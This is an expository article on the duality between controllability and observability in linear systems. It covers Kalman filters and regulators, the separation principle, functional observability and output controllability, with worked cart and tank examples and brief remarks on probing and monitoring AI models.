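Bernhard and Deschamps point out that the duality rests on a fact of linear algebra. A linear map is one-to-one, meaning it never sends two different vectors to the same place, if and only if its transpose is onto, meaning it reaches every vector in its target space. Observability requires the map from initial states to readings to be one-to-one. The transpose of this map takes weights to covectors, and controllability of the dual system requires the transpose to be onto.

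The duality also covers systems that are only partly observable. The covectors that the dual can reach are the observable ones, and the unobservable subspace is the set of states to which they all assign zero. For the cart with a speedometer, the dual can reach only multiples of "read off the velocity", which assign zero to every state in which the cart is at rest. The dimensions of the dual's reachable subspace and the unobservable subspace always add up to n.

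In 1960 Kalman assumed that A is invertible, so he did not need to distinguish between reaching a state from zero and driving that state to zero. Without that assumption there are two separate dualities. Observability of a system corresponds to reachability of its dual, and constructibility, the ability to work out the present state from past readings, corresponds to the ability to drive the dual to zero. The earlier example, in which the second variable stores the first one's old value and the sensor reads only the first, is constructible but not observable. From any state, some input drives its dual to zero in one step, but from zero the dual can reach only states whose second coordinate is zero.

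### Why states and covectors do not match up

Kalman warned that the match between the dual's transposed state and a state of the original system depends on the coordinates.

The cart with a speedometer shows the problem. The observable covector reads off the velocity, so its coordinates are (0, 1). Transposing it gives the state (0, 1), a cart at position 0 with velocity 1. If we replace the first coordinate with the cart's position after one more step of coasting, the covector's coordinates are still (0, 1). But the state (0, 1) is now a cart currently at position −1 with velocity 1, since it will reach position 0 one step later. Transposing the same covector has therefore given a different state. In both descriptions, however, the unobservable subspace consists of the carts at rest.

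Kalman pointed out in his 1968 lectures that speaking of "the observable states" requires choosing a complement to the unobservable subspace, and that the system does not determine this choice. One can require the complement to be perpendicular, but he calls this an arbitrary convention with no system-theoretic justification. The duality theorem holds in any coordinates because changing coordinates preserves rank. However, any claim that the direction used to read a quantity is also the direction along which it is stored or moved depends on the choice of coordinates. This distinction matters for probes, which are covectors, and steering vectors, which are vectors.

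### Variance and energy

The duality also holds for amounts. Suppose each reading has an independent random error with mean zero and variance 1, and the observer wants to estimate zᵀx(0) for some covector z. A weighted sum of the readings is unbiased, whatever the initial state, only if its covector p(0) equals z. In other words, the weights must drive the dual from zero to z. The errors in the readings add up to an error in the estimate whose variance is

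h(0)² + h(1)² + ... + h(N−1)²

This is also the energy of the weights when they serve as inputs to the dual. Finding the most accurate unbiased estimate and finding the lowest-energy input are therefore the same minimisation. **The least energy that drives the dual from zero to z in N steps equals the error variance of the best linear unbiased estimate of zᵀx(0) from N readings.** Both equal zᵀW⁻¹z, where W is the observability Gramian of the original system and the controllability Gramian of the dual.

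For the cart with a position sensor, given two readings and no pushes, the only unbiased linear estimate of the initial velocity is y(1) − y(0), which has a variance of 2, as calculated earlier. Its weights are −1 for the first reading and +1 for the second. Time runs backwards in the dual, so the weight of the last reading becomes the first input. Starting from (0, 0), the input +1 takes the dual to (1, 0). With no further input it would then move to (1, 1), but the input −1 takes it to (0, 1), the covector that picks out the velocity. The squares of the two inputs sum to 2, the same as the variance of the estimate.

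In the dual, this manoeuvre moves a cart one unit along its track, starting and ending at rest. It takes less energy when there is more time. With three steps, the lowest-energy inputs are ½, 0 and −½, and their energy is ½. The corresponding estimate of the velocity is half of y(2) − y(0), and its variance is ½, which matches the value from the Gramian. In continuous time, the earlier bound of 12/T³ on the energy for moving a cart one unit in time T also applies to estimation. If a coasting cart's position is measured throughout a time T, with white noise of unit strength, no unbiased estimate of its velocity can have a variance below 12/T³.

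The speedometer whose reading depends slightly on position comes equally close to failing in the estimation problem and in its dual. With C = (0.001, 1), estimating the initial position from two readings means multiplying the first by about a million and the second by about minus a million, then adding the results. In the dual, moving the state by one unit takes a force of about a million in one direction and then about a million in the other. The energy and the variance are both about 2 trillion. If z is not observable at all, no finite energy is enough to move the state as required, and no unbiased estimate exists.

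Kalman and Bucy (1961), in *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory*, identified the continuous-time version of this Gramian as R. A. Fisher's information matrix. When the errors are Gaussian with unit covariance and nothing disturbs the system, the Cramér–Rao inequality puts the same limit on the variance of every unbiased estimate, including nonlinear ones. So no other estimate from the same readings can have lower variance than the weighted sum unless it uses outside knowledge or accepts some bias.

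Kalman and Bucy also consider an observer who knows the variance of a particle's velocity in advance. The particle leaves the origin at an unknown constant velocity, and the observer continuously measures its position with added noise. The dual problem penalizes the input for missing a target in the velocity coordinate, in proportion to the prior variance of the velocity, rather than requiring it to hit the target exactly. If the observer already knows the velocity fairly well, the penalty is small and the observer can give the noisy readings less weight. As the prior variance grows, so does the penalty, and the problem approaches the unbiased one.

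At the end of his 1960 paper, Kalman asked whether one could measure controllability and observability numerically, instead of only saying whether a system has them. Variance and energy are such a pair of measures for linear systems, but Kalman wanted a more general pair. He expected Shannon information, which measures how much the readings reveal about the state, to have a dual that measures how much the inputs can affect the state, but he did not know what that dual would be.

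### Filters and regulators

The best-known use of duality connects the design of an *optimal regulator* with that of a *Kalman filter*. The regulator chooses inputs u that keep a system's state x near zero by minimising xᵀQx + uᵀRu, summed over all steps. The first term penalises distance from zero and the second penalises large inputs. The filter estimates the state of a system subject to random disturbances, using readings with random errors, and minimises the variance of its error. Like the observer described earlier, it runs a copy of the system and corrects it by a multiple of each discrepancy between the actual and predicted readings.

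Both problems lead to a *Riccati equation*, a matrix equation in which the unknown appears squared or, in discrete time, inside an inverse. Bernhard and Deschamps set out both. In the notation used here, the regulator's is

P(t) = AᵀP(t+1)A − AᵀP(t+1)B(BᵀP(t+1)B + R)⁻¹BᵀP(t+1)A + Q

and the filter's is

S(t+1) = AS(t)Aᵀ − AS(t)Cᵀ(CS(t)Cᵀ + M)⁻¹CS(t)Aᵀ + V

The matrix P(t) gives the lowest cost still to come, which is xᵀP(t)x from state x. S(t) is the covariance matrix of the filter's error, V that of the disturbances and M that of the sensor errors. Replacing A by Aᵀ and B by Cᵀ turns the first equation into the second, with these correspondences:

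| Regulator | Filter |
|---|---|
| state matrix A | Aᵀ |
| input matrix B | Cᵀ |
| cost of being away from zero, Q | covariance of the disturbances, V |
| cost of the inputs, R | covariance of the sensor errors, M |
| cost of the final state | uncertainty about the initial state |
| calculation runs back from the last step | calculation runs forward from the first step |
| feedback gain | transpose of the correction gain |

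The simplest case has a single number as its state. Let x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with a penalty of x² + u² at each step and no final step. P is then constant, and the equation reduces to P² = P + 1, so P is about 1.62. The best input is about −0.62x, which removes 62% of the deviation at every step. For the filter, let x drift at random with variance 1 per step, and let a sensor read it with an error of variance 1. The long-run error variance S satisfies S² = S + 1, so it is also about 1.62, and the filter corrects its estimate by 62% of each discrepancy between the reading and the estimate. A larger penalty on u reduces the fraction of the deviation that the regulator removes at each step, just as a noisier sensor reduces the fraction of each discrepancy that the filter corrects.

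Duality lets engineers solve and analyse one problem instead of two. They can use software for designing regulators to design filters by supplying Aᵀ and Cᵀ and transposing the answer. The same method works for simpler designs. The observer for the cart, which added twice the discrepancy to the position and the discrepancy itself to the velocity, comes from the controller g = −(2z₁ + z₂) for the dual. This controller drives the dual from any state to zero in two steps. For instance, it takes (3, 4) to (−7, 7) and then to (0, 0).

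Proofs also transfer between the two problems. In the regulator problem, controllability guarantees that the lowest cost stays finite however long the process runs. By duality, observability guarantees that the filter's error variance stays finite, even if the state grows without bound. Norbert Wiener had assumed in his earlier theory of filtering that the process generating the signal was stable, and Kalman and Bucy could drop that assumption. They reduced their proofs that the variance converges and that the filter is stable to proofs Kalman had already given for the regulator. Bernhard and Deschamps note that the weaker conditions of stabilizability and detectability are enough for the corresponding regulator results.

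The separation theorem, which Joseph and Tou proved in 1961 for discrete time, is needed to show that a filter and a regulator work well together on the same machine, because duality alone does not show this. When the system is linear, the noise Gaussian and the cost quadratic, the best controller uses the filter's estimate as if it were the true state. The duality theorem also does not explain every apparent dual pair. Bernhard and Deschamps write that the full extent of duality in this theory remains difficult to explain, and is even harder to explain in later methods that design controllers for the worst case.

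### Placing sensors and actuators

In a network of variables that affect one another, the entry of A in row i and column j gives the effect of variable j on variable i, which can be drawn as an arrow from j to i. Transposing A reverses every arrow. In the dual network, an actuator on variable i replaces a sensor that reads variable i.

An algorithm that finds the fewest actuators needed to control any linear network therefore also finds the fewest sensors needed to observe one. The user reverses the network's arrows, runs the algorithm and puts sensors where it places actuators. If the algorithm minimises the maximum energy needed to reach any target of unit length, the sensors it selects minimise the error variance of the least accurate estimate. Likewise, if no fast algorithm can solve the actuator problem for all networks, none can solve the sensor problem for all networks, because every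 network is the reversal of some network.

The answer for the reversed network is usually wrong for the original one. Suppose two upper tanks drain into a lower tank. At every step, the first passes on half of its water, the second passes on two thirds, and the lower tank loses three quarters of what it holds. A single sensor in the lower tank makes the system observable, because the upper tanks drain at different rates and their effects on its level can be told apart. But a pump in the lower tank has no effect on the upper ones. If each pump serves one tank, controlling the system takes two pumps, one in each upper tank. Reversing the arrows gives a network in which one tank feeds two others, and which needs one pump and two sensors.

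### Systems that change over time

If A, B and C vary with time, the covector argument still works, with the matrices of each step in their proper place:

p(t) = A(t)ᵀp(t+1) + C(t)ᵀh(t)

The dual must now run backward in time, using the original system's last matrices first. Kalman and Bucy define the dual's time as t* = −t, so the dual at time t* has the transposes of the original's matrices at time t.

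Suppose a sensor works until noon and then fails permanently. The system is not observable at noon, because later readings cannot determine its state at that time, but it may be constructible from earlier readings. The correct dual reverses time, so its actuator does not work until the moment that corresponds to noon. No input can move the dual away from zero by then, but later inputs may be able to bring it to zero from a nonzero state. Someone who transposed the matrices without reversing time would get an actuator that works until noon, might find that every state is reachable by then, and would wrongly conclude that the original system is observable at noon.

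The theorem therefore has to specify times. A system is observable at time t from its readings up to a later time t₁ if and only if its dual can reach every state at time −t with inputs that start at −t₁. Likewise, a system is constructible at time t from readings that began at t₀ if and only if its dual can be driven from any state at time −t to zero by time −t₀. In continuous time with constant matrices, the length of the interval doesn't matter, and these four properties either all hold or all fail. If the matrices vary with time, some of the properties can hold while others fail, even in continuous time.

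The rank tests built from powers of A also no longer apply. The Gramian replaces them, with the product of the successive matrices A(t) in place of each power of A, and it may need more than n readings, since a useful sensor might start working only later. Observability can also weaken over time. If a sensor's sensitivity halves every day, the system may be observable over every interval of a given length while the estimates get worse without limit. To guarantee a stable filter, Kalman and Bucy therefore require *uniform* observability and uniform controllability. Uniform observability means that the Gramian over a moving window of fixed length stays between two fixed positive bounds. Constant systems that are observable and controllable meet both requirements.

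*Duality Between Estimation and Control* (1972) extends the filter–regulator duality to linear systems with time delays, in which the present rate of change depends on past states. Extending it to nonlinear systems is harder. In his 1968 lectures, Kalman describes the principle as unproven outside the linear case and useful there mainly as an intuitive guide, although the last chapter constructs a dual for nonlinear maps that acts on functions of the outputs.

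## Why being able to monitor a system does not imply being able to control it

People can easily mistake the duality theorem for a claim about a single system. The mistaken argument goes like this:

1. This system is observable.
2. Observability and controllability are dual.
3. Therefore, this system is controllable.

Premise 2 is shorthand that leaves out the other system, the dual. *Controllability–Observability Duality*, a University of Illinois lecture slide, states the theorem for an observable system that has no input. Premise 1 implies only that the dual is controllable. The dual's inputs are the weights that an observer gives to the readings, and choosing those weights does not affect the machine. Astronomers can work out a comet's orbit from sightings, but that gives them no way to change it.

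Kalman pointed out in 1963 that the choice of outputs does not affect controllability, which depends only on A and B. Likewise, disconnecting every input to a system does not change its observability.

The frictionless cart is a counterexample to the argument even when it has an input. Suppose the only sensor measures position and the only input shifts the cart along the track, so that C = (1, 0) and B is the column (1, 0). By the rank tests, the system is observable but not controllable. If the cart starts with velocity 2, an observer can work out the velocity from two readings, but it stays at 2 because the input changes only the position.

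Now suppose the sensor measures velocity and the input is a force, which changes the velocity. This system is controllable but not observable. Someone can move the cart exactly 5 metres and stop it without knowing where on the track it is.

Apart from the order of the coordinates, these two systems are each other's duals. The theorem holds for them, since one is observable and the other is controllable, but neither has both properties. They also show that a system can be observable without being controllable even when the sensor and the input are in the same place.

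Language model researchers face a similar gap between monitoring and control. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) notes that a linear classifier trained on a hidden state can show what information the state encodes, but not how to control it.

### Four parts of a linear system

Part of a system can be uncontrollable, unobservable, or both. Kalman proved that, in suitable coordinates, the state of any linear system divides into four parts, according to whether the inputs can affect them and whether the outputs reveal them. Gilbert found the same division for systems whose eigenvalues are all different.

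Suppose four separate water tanks lose heat at different rates. Tanks 1 and 2 have heaters, and tanks 1 and 3 have thermometers.

| Part | Do inputs affect it? | Do outputs reveal it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable and visible | yes | yes | tank 1 |
| Steerable but hidden | yes | no | tank 2 |
| Visible but not steerable | no | yes | tank 3 |
| Neither | no | no | tank 4 |

The parts can affect one another, but only in certain directions. A steerable part never affects an unsteerable one, because the inputs would then reach the unsteerable part through it. A hidden part never affects a visible one, because it would then show up in the outputs. Each part has a fixed number of state variables, but the coordinates can be chosen in different ways. Kalman works through a system with one variable of each kind, in which the visible but unsteerable variable acts on both hidden ones. Those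 connections disappear in another choice of coordinates.

The parts need not match physical components. One of Kalman's examples is a circuit whose inductor and capacitor have values matched to its resistance. The state consists of the magnetic flux in the inductor and the charge on the capacitor. A voltage source drives the circuit, and an instrument measures the current. In suitable units, the voltage affects the sum of the flux and the charge but not their difference. The current depends on the difference and on the voltage itself, but not on the sum. Someone measuring the current can therefore monitor the difference but cannot use the source to control it. Once the difference has died away, the current is proportional to the voltage, and the circuit looks like a resistor from outside.

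### What input–output records can reveal

Suppose a tester starts with a system whose state is zero, applies inputs and records the outputs. The parts that are not steerable remain at zero. The inputs move the steerable but hidden part, which has no effect on the outputs. The record therefore depends only on the part that is both steerable and visible. The numbers CAᵏB, which determine the responses, are the same whether calculated from the whole system or from that part alone.

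The two carts show how much such a record can miss. From rest, both obey

y(t+1) = y(t) + u(t)

A one-variable system that adds up its inputs obeys the same equation, so no experiment that starts from rest can distinguish the three systems. But their states behave differently. After a single push, the cart with the speedometer rolls forever while its reading stays constant. The cart with the position sensor stays where the tester slides it, but if a bump gives it a velocity, no input can stop it.

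A *realization* of a set of responses is a linear system that produces them, and a *minimal realization* is one with the fewest state variables. Kalman proved that a realization is minimal if and only if it is both controllable and observable. For systems with constant matrices, all minimal realizations of the same responses differ only in their coordinates. The one-variable adder is the minimal realization for both carts. A tester who starts the system from rest can therefore identify only its controllable and observable part, up to a choice of coordinates. If the matrices vary with time, the tester may not even be able to tell whether the system is stable, because the same responses can have both stable and unstable realizations.

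Engineers often describe how a system's outputs respond to its inputs with a *transfer function*, a ratio of polynomials in a variable s. Kalman gives a three-variable example in which the factor s − 2 appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Cancelling it leaves a transfer function with two modes, which decay as e⁻ᵗ and e⁻³ᵗ. The cancelled factor belonged to a third mode, which grows as e²ᵗ, more than sevenfold per unit of time. Inputs can steer this mode, but it does not appear in the outputs, so a tester's inputs can set off the growth while the recorded responses look stable.

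Records that do not start from rest can reveal more. Hughes (2017), in *On reciprocal systems and controllability*, compares two systems whose state receives no input and whose output is the state plus the input. The state decays in one system and stays constant in the other. Their transfer functions are identical because, from rest, the output equals the input in both. From any other starting point, the output also includes the nonzero state, which distinguishes the two systems. A log of a system in ordinary use can therefore reveal an observable but uncontrollable part that experiments from a clean reset would miss. No record of the outputs can reveal the unobservable parts, whatever the starting point.

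Finite automata, which have a limited number of states and need not be linear, have a similar limit. Kalman compares his result with E. F. Moore's 1956 theorem. Suppose inputs can take an automaton from any state to any other. Among all the machines that no single experiment can distinguish from it, there is exactly one smallest machine, apart from the names of its states. The experimenter can identify this smallest machine but can't tell whether the real one has additional states.

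In black-box testing, the tester supplies inputs and sees only outputs. Repeating the same kind of test never exposes a hidden part, but adding a sensor can, because it changes which part a variable belongs to. Adding an input can likewise make a variable steerable. The division also depends on the tester's inputs, which may not include everything that acts on the system in use, such as the bump that sets the cart moving. A clean test record is therefore evidence only about behaviour that the tester's inputs can produce and instruments can record.

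### When the argument does work

The argument from observability to controllability works for a system that is a copy of its own dual. The condition is that some invertible matrix T satisfies

AᵀT = TA and Cᵀ = TB

Multiplying the system's state equation by T then gives the state equation of the dual, with z = Tx. **A system that meets this condition is observable if and only if it is controllable.** The proof takes two lines:

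(Aᵀ)ᵏCᵀ = (Aᵀ)ᵏTB = TAᵏB for every k, so

[Cᵀ, AᵀCᵀ, ..., (Aᵀ)ⁿ⁻¹Cᵀ] = T[B, AB, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B]

The matrix on the left is the transpose of the observability matrix, and the one that T multiplies is the controllability matrix. Transposing a matrix or multiplying it by an invertible one doesn't change its rank, so the two tests give the same result. For the ordinary cart, which has a position sensor and a force input, T swaps the two coordinates.

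In the simplest case, A is symmetric and C = Bᵀ, so T can be the identity matrix. A symmetric A means that any two variables affect each other equally, and C = Bᵀ means that the sensors and actuators are in the same places. Suppose three identical tanks stand in a row, and at each step the heat flow between two neighbours changes the temperature of each by a quarter of the difference between them. The rows of A are then (¾, ¼, 0), (¼, ½, ¼) and (0, ¼, ¾). If the heater and the thermometer are both in the same end tank, the system is controllable and observable. If both are in the middle tank, the system is neither, because the heater warms the two end tanks equally and swapping the end tanks' temperatures would not change the thermometer's readings.

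The condition therefore links the two properties but guarantees neither. Hughes gives a more elaborate example, an electrical network called a Bott–Duffin circuit, which has six state variables and meets the condition but is neither controllable nor observable.

Physical systems often have this kind of symmetry. In a *reciprocal* system, applying a signal at one terminal and measuring the response at another gives the same result as swapping the two terminals. van der Schaft, Sepulchre and Chaffey (2025), in *Symmetry in linear physical systems*, give the example of circuits made of resistors, capacitors, inductors and transformers. They also explain that a minimal reciprocal system has the same input–output behaviour as its dual, and that a unique matrix converts the state of one into the state of the other. (For some choices of inputs and outputs, these statements need changes of sign.)

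Engineers can also arrange for symmetric responses. According to *Controller Design for Space Structures with Collocated Sensors and Actuators* (Ikeda and Takeuchi, 1994), a structure with its sensors and actuators in the same places has symmetric responses whatever its mass, damping and stiffness.

But symmetric responses do not prove that T exists. *Cross-Gramian-Based Combined State and Parameter Reduction for Large-Scale Control Systems* (2013) describes every system with one input and one output as symmetric. That is true of the responses, since there are no two terminals to swap, but both of the carts that refuted the argument have one input and one output, and neither has a suitable T. T is guaranteed to exist only if such a system is minimal, which already implies that the system is controllable.

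When A is symmetric and C = Bᵀ, the observability and controllability Gramians are equal, so the directions that are hardest to observe also take the most effort to steer. For stable symmetric networks, *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) shows that the smallest eigenvalue of this Gramian falls exponentially as the number of nodes per sensor grows. A large network with few sensors can therefore pass the rank tests for observability and controllability and still have directions that are almost impossible to observe or steer.

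### Acting on measurements

A controller can act on measurements only if it receives them in time to choose the inputs. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) argues that observability tools for AI agents do not meet this requirement by themselves, because they collect logs and traces for people to inspect afterwards.

A controller that uses only a linear system's outputs can bring the state to zero from every starting point, at least in the limit, if and only if the system is stabilizable and detectable. This means that every mode that does not decay on its own must be both controllable and observable.

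A controller that relies on sensor readings can always bring the state to zero only if every persistent mode is both steerable and visible in those readings. If a persistent mode is not steerable, the controller cannot affect it. Gilbert proved that feedback leaves such modes unchanged. If a persistent mode is hidden, a run that starts at zero and a run that starts in that mode produce the same readings, so the controller applies the same inputs in both. The difference between the two states then persists or grows, so at least one of them does not go to zero.

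To see that the conditions are sufficient, combine the observer from earlier with a controller that treats the observer's estimate x̂ as the true state. The controller applies u = −Kx̂, where K is a matrix of fixed multiples, and the observer corrects its estimate by L times each discrepancy between the actual and predicted readings. If e = x − x̂ is the error in the estimate, then

x(t+1) = (A − BK)x(t) + BKe(t)

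e(t+1) = (A − LC)e(t)

The estimation error follows its own equation, which contains neither the feedback gain K nor the input. If the system is detectable, some observer gain L makes the error decay to zero, and if it is stabilizable, some K makes the state decay to zero once the error is gone. An engineer can therefore design the observer and the controller separately. This is the simplest form of the *separation principle*.

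We can combine an observer and a controller on the ordinary cart, which has a position sensor and a force as its input. The observer is the same as before, and the controller applies u = −(x̂₁ + 2x̂₂), which would stop the cart at zero in two steps if the estimate were correct. Suppose the cart starts at (10, 2) and the observer's first estimate is (0, 0).

| Step | True state | Estimate | Push |
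|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (12, 2) | (20, 10) | −40 |
| 2 | (14, −38) | (14, −38) | 62 |
| 3 | (−24, 24) | (−24, 24) | −24 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The observer takes two steps to find the state, and the controller takes two more to bring it to zero. While the estimate is still wrong, the controller acts on it and gives the cart a push of −40. The principle guarantees that the combination eventually works, but not that it behaves well at the start.

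It also depends on an accurate model. If each push has 20% less effect than the observer's B implies, the input no longer cancels out of the equation for the estimation error. A controller with access to the true state would still bring the cart to zero, but when it uses the observer's estimate, the cart swings back and forth, and the swings grow by about 7% per step.

### The separation principle under noise

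The separation theorem extends the principle to systems with random disturbances and sensor errors, where the regulator applies its feedback to the Kalman filter's estimate. The designer can calculate the feedback without knowing how noisy the sensors are, and the filter without knowing the regulator's weights Q and R.

Completing the square turns the cost into a constant plus a penalty for each departure of the input u from −Kx, the best input if the state x were known. Replacing x by x̂ + e, the best estimate plus its error, splits the penalty into two parts and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because no function of the readings so far can predict the error. The first part measures the departure of u from −Kx̂, and choosing u = −Kx̂ makes it zero. The second part depends only on the size of the estimation error.

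This argument works only if the controller can't influence the size of the estimation error. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that, in the linear Gaussian case, the known term Bu enters both the system and the filter, so it cancels out of the error. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, note that in continuous time this cancellation is not a complete proof, and that early papers often treated it as one. A nonlinear controller makes the signals non-Gaussian, so a proof must also show that it can't extract more information from the readings than a linear controller could. The usual discrete-time version avoids this problem because each input depends only on readings that the controller already has.

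The principle depends less on Gaussian noise than it may seem. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) proves it for an initial state with any distribution and attributes this result to linear dynamics, linear observations and a quadratic cost. Georgiou and Lindquist extend the principle to noise with sudden jumps, for controllers that meet a technical condition. Without Gaussian assumptions, however, the best estimate may be a nonlinear function of the readings, which is much harder to calculate than the Kalman filter's estimate.

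Separation also requires that the inputs have no limits and that the controller has a suitable record of the past. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) calls the data available at each decision the *information pattern* and identifies it as the main factor in whether separation applies.

Even for a nonlinear system, a controller that remembers all its readings and inputs can estimate the state and choose an action in separate steps. But the estimate is a whole probability distribution over states, and the best action may depend on how much the controller would learn by taking it. For example, if the cart's position sensor works only near the middle of the track, a controller that is unsure of the cart's position may do best to move the cart towards the middle first, even if that takes it away from its target.

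## Estimating only the part of the state that matters

The observers and controllers described so far deal with the whole state. Monitoring usually requires less information, such as the total heat in a group of tanks or one fact about what an agent is about to do. In a linear system, we can write the wanted quantities as z = Fx, where each row of F is a covector. We assume the rows are linearly independent, so no quantity is a linear combination of the others.

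The two identical tanks with a shared heater show how much easier it can be to estimate only part of the state. Their only sensor reports the sum of the two temperatures, so the system is not observable, but halving the first reading gives the average temperature.

### Functional observability

A system is *functionally observable* if its inputs and outputs over some finite time determine z(0) = Fx(0). *Functional observability and the design of minimum order linear functional observers* (Fernando, Trinh and Jennings, 2010) introduced the term while solving a problem that had been open for over four decades, how to estimate z with the smallest possible observer. For a single row of F the idea is older, since the condition is that the row is one of Kalman's observable covectors.

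Two initial states that give the same readings differ by an unobservable state v, and their values of z differ by Fv. The readings therefore determine z exactly when Fv = 0 for every unobservable v. This holds exactly when every row of F is in the *row space* of the observability matrix O, meaning it is a sum of multiples of O's rows. So **the system is functionally observable if and only if appending the rows of F to O does not raise its rank**. Some matrix G then satisfies F = GO, and the observer gets z(0) by multiplying the stacked readings by G. If F is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary rank test.

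A monitor that can determine z can also predict it. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, multiplying any row of O by A gives a row that is still in the row space of O, so if F passes the test, FA and FA² do too. These give the values of z one and two steps later without inputs, and the monitor can add the effect of any known inputs.

If z fails the test, it may still be *functionally detectable*, which means that any part of z that can't be determined from the outputs decays to zero on its own. For example, the temperature of the first tank is half the sum plus half the difference. Since the hidden difference fades, half the sum soon becomes a good estimate of that temperature.

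A direct extension of the eigenvalue test to z adds F to the stacked matrix of λI − A and C and checks that the rank stays the same at every eigenvalue. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*, show that this works if the eigenvectors of A span the whole state space but can fail otherwise. One of their counterexamples can be read as a vehicle with constant acceleration and an accelerometer as its only sensor, where z is the velocity. The hidden eigenvectors are states in which the vehicle is at rest, so z is zero and the system passes the test. But a vehicle moving at constant speed is also hidden, and the test misses it because its position changes, so its state is not an eigenvector. Fernando (2026), in *Unified Eigenvalue–Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems*, corrects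 the test by also checking generalized eigenvectors, which are states that become zero after enough multiplications by A − λI.

All of this assumes that the observer knows the inputs. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) extends the theory to systems with unknown inputs. Some quantities can still be recovered in such systems. In the ordinary cart with a position sensor, the initial velocity is y(1) − y(0) even if nobody recorded the pushes, because a push takes two steps to affect the position. But if an unrecorded input shifts the cart's position directly, y(1) − y(0) is the initial velocity plus the shift, and later readings can't separate the two.

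### Output controllability

A system is *output controllable* if, from any initial state, some input brings z to any chosen value in finite time. Despite the name, z need not be the measured output y. Multiplying the equation for x(n) by F gives

z(n) − FAⁿx(0) = F[B, AB, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B] × (list of inputs, latest first)

This equation has a solution for every left-hand side exactly when F times the controllability matrix has full row rank, meaning rank r if z contains r quantities. Montanari and colleagues note that this condition dates from 1960, half a century before functional observability was named.

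If z is a single quantity, F times the controllability matrix is a single row, which has full rank unless every entry is zero. The system is therefore output controllable if the inputs have any effect on z.

Let z be the position plus the velocity of the cart that someone can only slide along the track. With unit time steps, z is the position the cart would coast to one step later. From position 10 and velocity 2, the cart would coast to position 12, still with velocity 2, so z would be 14. Sliding it a further 16 makes z equal to 30. The velocity always stays at 2, but that doesn't matter to someone who cares only about z.

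### Weak duality and its proof

Functional observability and output controllability look like natural partners, since each replaces the whole state with Fx. The relationship goes fully in only one direction. Montanari and colleagues call it *weak duality*: **if a system is functionally observable, then its dual is output controllable for the same F.**

The controllability matrix of the dual is Oᵀ, so to prove this we need to show that FOᵀ has full row rank. If it did not, some nonzero row vector q would satisfy qFOᵀ = 0. Let w = qF, which is not zero because the rows of F are independent. Since wOᵀ = 0, w is perpendicular to every row of O. But functional observability means that w is a sum of multiples of those rows, so w is perpendicular to itself. The sum of the squares of its entries is then zero, so w is zero, a contradiction.

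The converse fails for the cart with a speedometer. Again let z be position plus velocity, so F = (1, 1), while C = (0, 1). Adding the row (1, 1) to O raises its rank from 1 to 2, so the system is not functionally observable. Two carts that start at positions 10 and 20, both with velocity 2, give the same readings, although z starts at 12 for the first and 22 for the second.

The dual of this system is

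z₁(t+1) = z₁(t)

z₂(t+1) = z₁(t) + z₂(t) + g(t)

The dual's controllability matrix has two columns, both equal to (0, 1). Multiplying it by F gives (1, 1), which has rank 1, so the dual is output controllable. For instance, an input of −10 takes the state from (3, 4) to (3, −3), where the two coordinates sum to zero. The input cannot change z₁, but it can adjust z₂ to give the sum any value.

The converse fails because someone setting a quantity can let everything else move, while someone reading it has to separate it from everything else that affects the readings. The dual's output controllability shows only that the speedometer gives some information about z. If position and velocity vary independently across carts and have equal variances, the speedometer accounts for half the variance of their sum, and the other half remains however many readings the observer takes. Such a reading could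 be useful as a statistical indicator, but the observer can't recover z from it.

Even for linear systems, the duality is weaker when only part of the state is monitored. Proving that the dual is controllable also proves that the original system is observable, but proving that the dual is output controllable does not prove that the original system's outputs determine the one quantity being monitored.

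### What the converse needs

*Strong duality* adds a condition under which the converse holds. The null space of the observability Gramian W is the unobservable subspace, and the *image* of W is the set of all vectors Wx. Montanari and colleagues prove that a system is functionally observable if and only if its dual is output controllable and F maps the image and the null space of W to perpendicular sets.

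If the dual is output controllable, this condition amounts to functional observability. Output controllability means that F maps the image of W onto every possible value of z. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of these values, so the condition requires F to map every unobservable state to zero, which is functional observability. Strong duality is therefore most useful when a system's structure guarantees the condition in advance.

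For example, if z is the temperature of one of the four unconnected tanks from earlier, two of which have thermometers, the readings reveal either all of z or none of it, never just part. Montanari and colleagues prove a more general version for symmetric systems in which each wanted quantity belongs to a single mode and the sensors respond to different modes in perpendicular directions. When F is the identity, the condition always holds, and strong duality becomes the ordinary duality theorem.

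We should be suspicious of the word "perpendicular" here, because whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose we describe the speedometer cart by the pair (position plus velocity, velocity). The sum is now the first coordinate, so F = (1, 0), while C is still (0, 1). The dual's input has no effect on its first coordinate, so the dual is not output controllable and the counterexample disappears. The cart and speedometer are the same as before, and the observer still can't determine the sum.

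The problem comes from using the same F on both systems. The dual's state is a covector, so applying F to it pairs one covector with another. The result depends on the coordinates, but functional observability does not. If functional observability fails, some combination of the rows of F lies outside the row space of O. We can then choose coordinates that make this combination perpendicular to every row of O, and in those coordinates the dual is not output controllable. Therefore, a system is functionally observable exactly when its dual is output controllable in every choice of coordinates.

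### An exact dual and a separation principle

As shown earlier, readings determine a covector's value if and only if some input drives the dual from zero to that covector. Functional observability therefore holds exactly when the dual can reach every row of F, written as a column. Fernando and Darouach (2025), in *Functional Controllability, Functional Stabilizability, and the Generalized Separation Principle*, call this property *functional controllability*. Fernando notes that functional controllability implies output controllability, but not the reverse. For example, in the speedometer cart's dual, an input can give z₁ + z₂ any value, but no input can take the dual from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because z₁ stays at zero.

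Engineers often want to control z as well as estimate it. Montanari, Duan and Motter used strong duality to find when feedback can control a target, and obtained a separation principle for z. Fernando reaches a similar result by a different method. A controller for z must account for every quantity that affects z's future, and these quantities are given by the rows of F, FA, FA² and so on. His theorem requires that z be functionally observable and that the inputs can influence every nonzero covector formed by combining these rows.

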